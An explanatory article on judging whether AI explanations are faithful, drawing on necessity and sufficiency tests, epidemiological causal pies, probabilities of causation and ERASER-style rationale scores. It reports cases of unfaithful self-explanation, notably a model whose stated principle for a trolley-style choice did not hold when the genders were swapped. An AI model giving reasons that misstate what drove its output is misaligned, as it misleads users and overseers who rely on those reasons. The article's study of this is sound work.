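# Sufficiency and necessity as tests of whether an AI system's explanation is faithful

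## What it means to say a stated reason drove the output

Many AI systems give a reason along with their output. A credit model returns a refusal with the factors behind it, and a chatbot answers a question and then explains the answer. People rely on these reasons to find errors and contest decisions, which only makes sense if the stated reason is the one that drove the output. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), American law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must match the factors the creditor actually scored.

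Two simple tests can check a stated reason. The first tests whether the reason was necessary for the output, by removing it, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the output changes. The second tests whether it was sufficient, by keeping it, removing everything else, and seeing whether the output stays the same. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) calls necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". The difficulty is that the same explanation can pass one test and fail the other, even when neither test is mistaken.

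### Forms of explanation

The simplest explanation of a text classifier's output is a few phrases of the input, highlighted as the basis for the label. Researchers call these phrases a rationale, though the word can also cover a reason stated in other terms. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer.

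Importance scores give every feature of the input a number for its share in the output. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a refused loan where income is scored as the most important feature and credit card debt is scored as contributing nothing. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory to average how much a feature adds when it joins different groups of the other features. Keeping only the few top-scoring features turns the scores into a rationale.

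A language model can also give its own account of which factors influenced its output, without an outside method computing them. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models match made-up clients with financial advisors and list the three client features, out of 18, that most influenced the choice.

The last form is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Each sentence in it is a candidate reason. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes tests that delete one sentence at a time and then present each sentence alone.

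### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's output, whether or not people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that it is dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes what actually produced the prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

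An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so testing it on users does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would put them on their guard, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Agreement with human annotators does not establish faithfulness either, and DeYoung and colleagues treat it only as a measure of plausibility. To test faithfulness, they delete the rationale, or keep only the rationale, and measure how the model's confidence changes.

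Even a current model's explanation can look good and still be unfaithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal and the principle still applied. The principle may have contributed to the first answer, but it was not sufficient to determine it.

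Mayne and colleagues had other models predict how 18 language models would answer slightly changed questions, with and without seeing the original explanation. Seeing the explanation closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without it and perfect accuracy, but 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. Researchers disagree about why explanations help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, so a coherent justification may have little to do with what caused the output. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, which seems to show some self-knowledge. This finding is about averages, though, so someone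 who wants to know whether a particular refusal letter gives the real reason needs a test of that letter.

### One lending rule and two applicants

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan if

(low income **and** large loan) **or** (recent default **and** short credit history),

and approves it otherwise. The example is invented, and its advantage is that the whole rule is in view, so there is no doubt about what the model does.

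A stated reason is *necessary* if the output would have been different without it, and *sufficient* if it would have produced the output without the other changeable information. The *removal test* for necessity is to take away the stated reason, leave the rest, and see whether the output changes. The *retention test* for sufficiency is to keep the stated reason, take away the rest, and see whether the output stays the same. In the loan example, taking away a condition means replacing it with its harmless opposite, such as an adequate income for a low one or a clean record for a recent default. If the reason names several conditions, they are removed or kept as a group.

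The word "changeable" excludes the parts of the input that define the decision, which must stay fixed. When Pawar and colleagues blanked out a client's other features, they kept the list of available advisors because without it there would have been nothing to choose from.

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" come from logic but are used here in a causal sense, and Watson and colleagues warn that the two senses differ. In logic, if one thing is necessary for a second, the second is sufficient for the first. Causal relations cannot be reversed this way. A low income may be a necessary cause of a refusal, but the refusal does not cause the low income.

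Suppose Ana has a low income and wants a large loan, but has never defaulted and has a long credit history. The model refuses her, and the stated reason is "low income and large loan". If she had an adequate income and wanted a modest loan, the model would approve her, so the reason passes the removal test. Everything else about her application is already harmless, so making it harmless while keeping the low income and large loan changes nothing. The model still refuses her, and the reason passes the retention test too.

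Ben has all four conditions. The model refuses him too, and his letter gives the same reason as Ana's. With only the low income and the large loan, the model would still refuse him, so the reason passes the retention test. Without those two, his recent default and short history would still be enough for a refusal, so the reason fails the removal test. The lending rule and the wording of the reason are the same for both letters, and only the rest of the application differs.

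Other reasons that a letter to Ben might have given fare differently:

| Reason stated to Ben | Removal test: take it away | Retention test: keep only it |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and large loan | Still refused: fails | Still refused: passes |
| Low income and recent default | Approved: passes | Approved: fails |
| All four conditions | Approved: passes | Still refused: passes |
| Low income alone | Still refused: fails | Approved: fails |

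"Low income and recent default" is an odd reason to give, since the lender refuses nobody on those two grounds alone. It passes the removal test because it includes one condition from each pair, so removing those conditions breaks both pairs. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, would call it a necessary reason, meaning a smallest set of facts that can reverse the decision if altered in the right way. In a similar example of theirs, a college rejects an applicant on two overlapping grounds, and one necessary reason combines a low SAT score from one ground with a failed essay from the other.

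The full list of four conditions passes both tests, but so would any three of them. Passing both tests therefore doesn't show that every condition on the list needed to be there. An explanation that repeated the entire application would always pass the retention test.

"Low income" alone fails both tests, as would an irrelevant fact about Ben, such as the colour of his front door. But low income, unlike the colour of his door, is one of two facts that together would have been enough to have the application rejected.

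### Joint causes and redundant causes

Two kinds of causal structure produce these results. *Joint causes* produce the output only together. In Ana's case, low income and a large loan are joint causes. Neither would have produced the output alone, so the reason "low income" passes the removal test but fails the retention test. *Redundant causes* are present together, but each would have produced the output without the other. Ben's two pairs are redundant causes of his refusal. Each pair passes the retention test but fails the removal test, because the other pair would still produce the refusal. Epidemiologists draw these structures as causal pies, and causal modellers express necessity and sufficiency as probabilities, called PN and PS.

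Redundancy also makes it hard to attribute a decision to one reason. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) describe a college that uses a yes-or-no rule to admit an applicant, Greg. He had passed the entrance exam and had applied before, which was enough for admission. He also had work experience, which was enough when combined with the exam. Since there are two sufficient reasons, Darwiche and Hirth decline to say that the college admitted Greg because of either one. They can still say that the exam was necessary, as it belongs to both. Ben's two pairs, by contrast, share no condition, so no single fact about him was necessary for the refusal.

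A feature can fail one or both tests even when the model's rule contains no explicit "or". In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) use a small scoring model with three yes-or-no features, worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and a positive output at scores of 0.5 or more. With all three features present, the score is 0.6. Removing the large feature flips the output, but that feature alone scores only 0.4, so it is necessary but not sufficient. Removing one small feature leaves the score at 0.5, and the output stays positive because the other small feature can take its place. Each small feature is therefore unnecessary, and it is also insufficient because it scores only 0.1 on its own.

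On real data, the same researchers found that the features LIME and SHAP rank highest are often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. In two of their datasets, on income and German credit, they found more ways to reverse a prediction by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. This may be partly because there are more features outside the top three to change. Even so, a high importance score does not guarantee that a feature is necessary or sufficient.

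Necessity and sufficiency can also differ in language models. Pawar and colleagues ranked the features that each model had named, once by how often changing a feature changed the recommended advisor and once by how often keeping only that feature preserved the recommendation. The two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 is full agreement. The correlation was higher, from 0.38 to 0.87, when the models judged how risky a prompt was.

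Testing a language model is harder in practice than testing the loan rule. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, so an edit may not be the cause of a changed answer. Pawar and colleagues ran each edited input three times and recorded how often the output changed. Others record only whether the prediction changes, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does, or measure how much the model's confidence falls.

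Better measurement will not settle what to do when the verdicts differ, because researchers do not agree on what a good result is. DeYoung and colleagues count it in a rationale's favour if the rationale alone is enough to produce the output. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, which tests single sentences of a chain of thought, treats high necessity and low sufficiency as the mark of a faithful model. In one of its examples, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps before labelling the sentiment of a text. Deleting any one step left the label unchanged, and each step alone was enough to produce it. The paper calls such reasoning decorative. But Ben's refusal shows the same pattern, and there each pair of conditions was a good ground for refusing.

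Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the explanations themselves. A rationale can be read as claiming that the output depends on the listed features or that those features are enough to support it, and a bare list doesn't show which is meant. If Ben believes his letter, raises his income, asks for a smaller loan and reapplies, the lender will turn him down again. "Low income and recent default" would have been more useful to him, since fixing both would get him the loan. An auditor who wants to know on what grounds this lender refuses people would find that pair useless and the reason in the letter correct. Which verdict should count, and for what purpose?

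## Necessary and sufficient causes in epidemiology and causal modelling

Testing an explanation requires first deciding whether it claims necessity or sufficiency, which people have long confused. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, quote the philosopher David Hume, who in 1748 called one thing the cause of another if things of the second kind always follow things of the first, which is close to sufficiency. Hume's next sentence begins "Or in other words" but says that without the first thing the second would never have existed, which is necessity. Pearce and Vandenbroucke point out that the two definitions are not equivalent.

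Epidemiologists faced this problem in legal claims over hazardous exposures. A court wants to know how likely it is that the exposure caused a particular person's illness, and the answer depends on what "caused" means.

### Causal pies

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which causes work in groups. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that together produce the outcome, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. "Minimal" means that if any one condition were missing, the rest would not produce the outcome. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie with the component causes as its slices, and the disease begins when a pie is complete. Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and the same component cause can be part of more than one.

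Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use a light switch to show that an effect can depend on several causes together. Someone who flips the switch and sees the light come on takes the switch to be the cause. But the light also needs a working bulb, good wiring and a supply of power, and the switch stands out only because it is usually the last of these to change. The components don't have to act at the same time. In another example, a head injury permanently damages a person's balance, and many years later that person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail are all components of the same sufficient cause.

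Smoking is only a component cause of lung cancer, since many smokers never get the disease. It needs other components, such as a genetic susceptibility. Researchers rarely know all the components, so they usually add a slice labelled U to the pie for the unknown ones. A component that appears in every pie is necessary for the disease. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the tuberculosis bacterium, which is necessary for every case of tuberculosis but never causes the disease by itself.

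The lending rule from the previous section has two pies with two slices each, and all four slices are present in Ben's application. "Low income" on its own failed both tests there, even though it was plainly part of the lender's grounds for refusing him. In the 1960s the philosopher John Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his example, a short circuit sets fire to a house. The short circuit was insufficient alone because it needed flammable material nearby. The two together were enough for a fire, but they were unnecessary because lightning or arson could also have burned the house down. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, treats Rothman's component causes as INUS conditions. Ben's low income is therefore an INUS condition of his refusal, unlike an irrelevant detail such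 as the colour of his front door.

A cause can be necessary for a disease in general or only for a particular case of it. Rothman and Greenland observe that most known causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease, yet removing one of them can still prevent many cases. Smoking is not necessary for lung cancer in general, because non-smokers get it too, but it was necessary in smokers who would not otherwise have developed the disease. The removal test concerns particular cases, so it can show whether a loan refusal depended on the applicant's low income, but not whether the lender also refuses people with high incomes.

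### Why the shares add up to more than 100 per cent

Responsibility for an outcome cannot be divided among causes that are all necessary for it. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014) show this in *The causal pie model* with a lighting example adapted from Rothman. The lights in a house need bulbs, wires, switches in the right position, a power grid and a source of power. If any of the five is missing, the house is dark, so each is fully responsible for the light, and the total comes to 500 per cent.

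Rothman and Greenland make the same point with invented disease rates. Suppose that 12 in every 100,000 people who both smoke and drink get head or neck cancer each year. The rate is 3 among people who only drink, 4 among people who only smoke and 1 among people who do neither, and all of these differences are causal. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 per cent. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 per cent. The shares add up to 142 per cent because at least 5 of the 12 cases needed both smoking and alcohol and are counted twice.

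In the 1970s, scientists at the American National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work accounted for as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that these left far less than 40 per cent for work. The estimate may well have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that every case of cancer has a single cause.

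They also describe yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain gets it. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain but feeds some of the birds white corn, will blame the diet. Each is right about what varies in their own flock. But every bird with yellow shanks needed both the genes and the corn, and there is no sensible way to split the causation between them. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a continuing debate about totals above 100 per cent.

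Redundant causes lower the total instead. The lender would still refuse Ben if only one of his two pairs of conditions were absent, so by the same method each pair accounts for none of his refusal. The shares add up to zero, even though the lender had no other grounds for refusing him.

### Etiologic cases and excess cases

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found a similar problem in epidemiology textbooks, which used "attributable to the exposure" for two different things. An *etiologic case* is a case of disease that the exposure helped to cause. An *excess case* is one that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. All excess cases are etiologic, but if the exposure makes a person ill sooner and they would have fallen ill before the study ended anyway, their case is etiologic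 but not excess.

Greenland and Robins imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them get leukaemia, none in the first five years and six in the last five. The radiation may have brought forward by five years every leukaemia that was going to happen. It would then have helped to cause all 24 cases, but only the last six would have fallen outside the 20 years without it. Alternatively, it may have produced dangerous mutations in six soldiers, causing their leukaemia, and had no effect on the rest. Both explanations give six excess cases, a quarter of the total. The etiologic cases, those the radiation helped to cause, number 24 under the first explanation and six under the second.

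To tell which story is true, researchers need to know something about how radiation leads to leukaemia. A perfect comparison group of unexposed soldiers would not be enough, because it would have 18 cases under both stories.

An exposure can cause every death in a group without producing any excess deaths by the end of follow-up. Greenland and Robins give the example of everyone born in the United States in 1860 who developed overt rabies, followed for 120 years after infection. Rabies killed them all, so every death is an etiologic case. But they would all have died by then anyway, so there are no excess deaths. They also describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death, whether the shell would have killed him ten seconds later or he would have lived another 70 years.

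### Five cases of liver cancer

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, traced the gap to people who complete more than one sufficient cause. They illustrate this with an invented cohort in which liver cancer has only two sufficient causes. One consists of a gene deletion (GSTm1), aflatoxin (a toxin from mould) and some unknown factors. The other consists of hepatitis C, alcohol and some other unknown factors. The deletion is the exposure under study. A researcher follows 100 people with the deletion and 100 counterparts who are identical except that they lack it. For simplicity, all 200 have the unknown factors from the start. After 12 years, five of the exposed people and three of the unexposed have liver cancer.

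The example's advantage is that it comes with the full history of each person, which no real study has. The five exposed cases went as follows:

| Exposed case | Pie that caused the cancer | Did the other pie fill up later? | Counterpart without the deletion | Role of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD1 | Deletion and aflatoxin | No | Stayed healthy | Acted, and was necessary |
| GD2 | Hepatitis C and alcohol | No | Fell ill | Did not act |
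| GD3 | Deletion and aflatoxin (year 4) | Yes (year 8) | Fell ill in year 8 | Acted, but was not necessary |
| GD4 | Hepatitis C and alcohol | Yes | Fell ill | Did not act |
| GD5 | Deletion and aflatoxin | No | Stayed healthy | Acted, and was necessary |

The deletion therefore acted in three of the five cases and was necessary in two. The researcher sees only the totals and divides the risk in the exposed group by the risk in the unexposed group, which gives an excess risk ratio of 0.05/0.03, or about 1.7. To measure everything the deletion did, the denominator should count only the exposed people who would have fallen ill at the same moment without it. These are GD2 and GD4, so the etiologic risk ratio is 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. The two ratios differ only because of GD3, whose counterpart also had cancer by year 12. If GD1 had been redundant in the same way, the excess risk ratio would have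 dropped to 1.25, but the etiologic risk ratio would still have been 2.5.

Randomising people to the exposure would not help, because the two groups are already as comparable as they could be. Using rates, which account for how long each person stayed healthy, gives 1.7 again. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* has an even smaller example, with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, their twin dies later in the study, and the other two survive. Half of each group dies, so the risks are equal even though the exposure killed someone.

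How often redundancy occurs depends on how common the components are and whether the pies share any. Gatto and Campbell calculate that if an exposed person needs one further component to complete the first pie and two different ones to complete the second, and 40 per cent of people have each component, 6.4 per cent of exposed people will complete both. If 60 per cent have one of the components, the figure rises to 9.6 per cent. If the pies share a component, so that two components at 40 per cent are enough to complete both, it is 16 per cent. When a shared component arrives last, it completes both pies at once. This is *overdetermination*, in which redundant causes act at the same time. Otherwise one pie is completed before the other, as with GD3. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect that the other would have produced in its absence.

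Gatto and Campbell worry that a researcher who overlooks redundancy will recommend the wrong remedy. Suppose that most people in some region are exposed to aflatoxin as children and to alcohol much later, so that the causal pie for liver cancer that contains aflatoxin is nearly always completed first. Because of redundancy, a study might miss the effect of aflatoxin and identify alcohol as the cause. A campaign against drinking would then leave liver cancer almost as common as before.

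### Is redundancy a real category?

Poole (2010) objected in a reply, *How many are affected?*, that "redundancy" depends on when the investigator decides to stop looking. The deletion brought GD3's cancer forward from year 8 to year 4, so it raised her risk of getting cancer within six years but did not change her risk within two or 12. Poole thought it simpler to say that the exposure hastened the disease, and doubted that this needs any deeper explanation than a person's *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to that person with and without the exposure.

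Poole also found the example unrealistic, because none of the 200 adults dies in 12 years. Poole even found it inconsistent, because GD3 completed a second sufficient cause in year 8 and so should have developed liver cancer a second time. If she did not, some component of that cause must have been missing.

Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, replied that a simplifying assumption is legitimate if it could be true or if dropping it would leave the argument unchanged, and that theirs qualified. They added that methodologists often assume there is no redundancy, an assumption that cannot be true and sometimes changes the result. They held that potential outcomes reveal the difference between etiologic and excess cases, but that causal pies are needed to show what makes redundancy more or less common.

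Poole is right that the label "excess" depends on the length of the study, and the reply treats the missing second cancer as another harmless simplification without really explaining it. But the objection applies only to sufficient causes that are completed at different times. Ben's two pairs are both present when the model scores him, and together they can produce only one refusal.

Ben's case also shows why potential outcomes are not enough. Suzuki sorts people into four types according to what an exposure would do to them. "Doomed" people fall ill with or without it, "causal" people only with it, "preventive" people only without it, and "immune" people in neither case. Whether the exposure is having a low income and a large loan or having a green front door, Ben is doomed, because he is refused with or without it. The scheme therefore cannot distinguish the lender's reason from the front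 door. Suzuki calls the sufficient-cause model the finer of the two because a person has only one response type but may have several pies, or none, that the exposure could complete. The low income and large loan complete a pie, while the door is not part of any. A tester can recover this difference from the outputs, but only by also changing the default and the credit history, as the retention test does.

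### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined PN, PS and a joint form of the two in 1999, and Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), worked out how far data can reveal them. For an exposure and a disease, the definitions are:

- **PN**, the probability of necessity, is the probability that a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure.
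- **PS**, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that a person who was unexposed and stayed well would have fallen ill with the exposure.
- **PNS**, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the probability that a person would fall ill with the exposure and stay well without it.

PN is the probability that someone with both the exposure and the disease would not have developed the disease without the exposure. PS is the probability that someone with neither would have developed the disease if exposed. PNS is the proportion of Suzuki's causal type in the whole population.

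No study can count these people directly because each person is either exposed or not. Two assumptions make the calculation possible. The first is *exogeneity*, meaning that the exposed and unexposed groups would respond the same way to the same treatment, as they would if exposure had been assigned at random. The second is *monotonicity*, meaning that the exposure never prevents the disease in anyone.

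Monotonicity rules out the preventive type, which leaves the doomed, the causal and the immune. In the unexposed group only the doomed fall ill. In the exposed group the doomed and the causal do. By exogeneity the two groups contain the same mixture of types, so subtracting one risk from the other gives the proportion of the causal type. If R1 is the risk in the exposed group and R0 the risk in the unexposed group, then

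PNS = R1 − R0

PN = (R1 − R0) / R1

PS = (R1 − R0) / (1 − R0)

PN is the number of people of the causal type divided by the number who fall ill when exposed, and PS is the same number divided by the number who stay well when unexposed. In the liver cancer cohort R1 is 0.05 and R0 is 0.03, so PNS is 0.02, PN is 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.40 and PS is 0.02/0.97, or about 0.02. The individual histories confirm these figures. Of the five exposed people who fell ill, two (GD1 and GD5) would have stayed well without the deletion. Of the 97 unexposed people who stayed well, two (the counterparts of GD1 and GD5) would have fallen ill with it.

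But the deletion acted in three of the five cases, a proportion of 0.60. PN excludes GD3 for the same reason that the risk ratio does: she would have had cancer by year 12 anyway. PN is therefore the proportion of excess cases among the exposed cases, and reading it as the probability that the exposure contributed to a case gives too low a number whenever there is redundancy. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, describes a closely related mistake as a common fallacy, in which people take the excess rate of disease among the exposed for the probability that the exposure contributed to a given case.

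The mistake matters in court because, as Tian and Pearl note, courts have often used a doubled risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. PN is above one half whenever the exposure more than doubles the risk. In the liver cancer cohort the risk rises by a factor of only 1.7, so a claim would fail under the courts' threshold, even though the deletion helped to cause most of the exposed cases. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, points out that a risk ratio below 2 does not by itself show that causation is unlikely.

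Without monotonicity, the data give only a range for each probability. The figures of 5 and 3 in 100 would also fit a deletion that caused all five exposed cases and prevented illness in three other people. PN could then be anything from 0.40 to 1, and PS and PNS anything from about 0.02 to 0.05. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges by using whatever part of the causal structure is already known.

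Exogeneity fails when people choose their own exposure, and this can greatly change PN. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 not given it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Together these data give a PN of 1, although the trial alone would suggest only (16 − 14)/16, or 0.125. The trial shows that 1.4 per cent of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 deaths among non-users already make up 1.4 per cent of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, so every user who died would have lived without the drug.

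Mr B did not take the drug and survived. The probability that it would kill him is the probability of sufficiency (PS), which is between 0.002 and 0.031 based on the same data. The drug would therefore be unlikely to kill Mr B, even though it was certainly necessary for Mr A's death.

### What carries over to AI models

Most of these methods exist because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. With an AI model, a tester can observe both cases, for example by running the lender's model on Ben's application, changing his income and running it again. With both outputs for every applicant, the tester can calculate PN and PS by counting, without assuming monotonicity or worrying that applicants chose their own exposure. Researchers have estimated both for language models in this way.

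Suppose the lender refused 100 applicants who had a low income and wanted a large loan, and 30 of them, like Ben, also had a recent default and a short credit history. If a tester gives all 100 an adequate income and a modest loan, the model approves 70 of them, so PN is 0.70. For a single applicant, the change either reverses the refusal or does not. These results assume that nothing else about the model changes between runs. Tian and Pearl list constant background conditions as a requirement for using these probabilities to predict the effect of an action. A fixed scoring rule meets this requirement, but a chatbot whose answers vary from run to run does not.

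Rerunning the model does not remove redundancy. Gatto and Campbell gave their researcher a perfect counterpart for every exposed person, which is the most any rerun can provide, and the comparison still missed GD3. In principle, the researcher could have detected her case by comparing each exposed person with their counterpart when the exposed person fell ill, because in year 4 GD3 had cancer and her counterpart did not. The lender's model gives one answer after it has received the whole application, so there are no earlier outputs to compare. If the program checked one pair first and stopped there, that pair produced the answer, but no change to the application would reveal this. Tian and Pearl say that PN and PS are too crude for processes with several stages, where the definition of a cause has to include the steps between cause and effect.

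PS and the retention test both measure sufficiency, but they can disagree because they start from different cases. The retention test starts from a refused application. PS starts from approved applicants who lack the reason, then adds it and leaves everything else unchanged. Ana's low income alone failed the retention test. But suppose that 20 per cent of approved applicants with adequate incomes want large loans. If all the approved applicants with adequate incomes had low incomes instead, the lender would refuse that 20 per cent, so PS is 0.20. At a branch where everybody wants a large loan, PS would be 1. Like the farmer whose birds all ate yellow corn, an auditor at that branch could easily mistake one component for the whole cause. A PS value therefore means little without a description of the cases behind it. The result of the retention test depends on what the tester counts as harmless.

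To work out what would have happened without a cause, we have to specify how the cause would have been removed. Höfler borrows from Greenland the case of a lifelong heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54, and considers how long he would have lived if he had not died of it. If he had never smoked, his risk of heart disease and other cancers would also have been lower, and he might have lived for many more years. If chemotherapy had cured him, those other risks would have remained and he might have gained much less. Specifying the alternative is easier for the lender's form, where an adequate income is an obvious replacement for a low one, than for a sentence in a film review, which has no obvious opposite.

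## Scoring a highlighted rationale by deleting it and by keeping only it

A tester can delete a phrase from a film review and run the classifier again, even if the phrase has no obvious opposite to replace it with. DeYoung and colleagues made this a standard procedure for text classifiers with ERASER, which has one score for deleting the rationale and another for keeping only the rationale. Researchers still use both scores on large language models, as in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026). Text with words missing can be unlike the model's usual input, and this may itself change the output.

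### The two scores

A text classifier gives each label a probability and outputs the most probable one. Call the full text x and the rationale r, and let p stand for the probability of the label that the model predicts from the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency score = p(x) − p(r alone)

All these probabilities are for the same label, even if the model would choose another label for the shortened text. Comprehensiveness is a graded removal test, so a large value counts in the rationale's favour. The sufficiency score is a graded retention test on which a highly sufficient rationale scores close to zero, so a small value counts in its favour. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident in the label after the rationale was deleted, which would be strange if the rationale were the basis for that label.

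Suppose a model labels two film reviews positive, each with a probability of 0.95, and the rationale for both is "superbly acted". One critic spends the rest of the review summarising the plot. The other also praises the script and the music. With invented probabilities, the scores are:

| Rest of the review | Rationale alone | Rationale deleted | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
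| Plot summary | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| More praise | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

"Superbly acted" looks sufficient in both reviews, but it looks comprehensive only in the one where the rest of the text is plot summary. In the other review, the label stays positive after the phrase is deleted because the script and the music are praised too. The praise for the acting and the praise for the script and music are redundant causes of the positive label. The two reviews differ in the same way as Ana's and Ben's loan applications.

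Real texts show the same pattern. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment that contains two insults, only one of which an annotator had highlighted. Keeping only the highlighted insult preserved all of the classifier's confidence that the comment was a personal attack, but deleting it lowered that confidence by only 0.001. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) treats the top-scoring 10 per cent of words in film reviews as the rationale. The model's confidence averaged 85.8 per cent with only these words and 77.7 per cent with these words deleted.

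Hsia and colleagues also reverse the sign of the sufficiency score, so that high is good, and add the two scores. The full-text probability cancels, leaving p(r alone) − p(x without r). For "superbly acted", this is 0.63 in the review with the plot summary and 0.03 in the one with more praise. A total near zero can mean either that the rationale and the rest of the text can each produce the label, as with redundant causes, or that neither can, as with joint causes. Readers need to see the two scores separately to tell which.

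### From importance scores to rationales

Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of picking out a phrase, so the tester has to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues' simplest answer is to use the average number of words that people highlighted per example in the dataset.

Their other answer is to delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the falls in probability. If the falls are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65, the average is 1.80/6, or 0.30, because the formula also counts the starting point, where nothing is deleted and the fall is zero. If another method ranked the important words lower, the falls might be 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.65, and the average would be only 0.17. For the sufficiency score, the tester keeps each group of words instead of deleting it. Researchers call such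 averages the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

To put the average of 0.17 in context, DeYoung and colleagues also scored words ranked at random. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness score of 0.187 and a sufficiency score of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for the random ranking. On a dataset of factual claims, attention (the weights a neural network places on different words) scored 0.037 and 0.122, almost the same as the random ranking's 0.034 and 0.122. Attention agreed with human highlights better than LIME did in five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness in all seven, so the more plausible method was often less faithful by this measure.

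The fixed percentages suit long texts better than short ones. The average film review in ERASER has 774 tokens (words or word fragments), so its top 1 per cent is seven or eight tokens. The average text in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has 16 tokens, so even its top 5 per cent is less than one token. This may be one reason why LIME's average sufficiency score on e-SNLI was 0.389.

Other researchers have changed the formulas. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability, which would raise the 0.65 in the first example to 0.68. High sufficiency is good in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, as in Carton and colleagues' version, so a sufficiency of 0.9 can be very good in one paper and very bad in another.

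### Correcting for what the model does with no text

Low comprehensiveness can come from redundancy, but also from a bias towards one label that the model shows even on blank input. Carton and colleagues give the example of the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", which a classifier labelled as free of personal attacks. The annotators had nothing to highlight, so the rationale was empty. It still scored 0.971 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect, because the classifier predicts "no attack" for a blank comment.

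Carton and colleagues therefore also measure the *null difference*, the fall in probability when the whole text is gone, and express the other falls as shares of it:

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without r)] / [p(x) − p(no text)]

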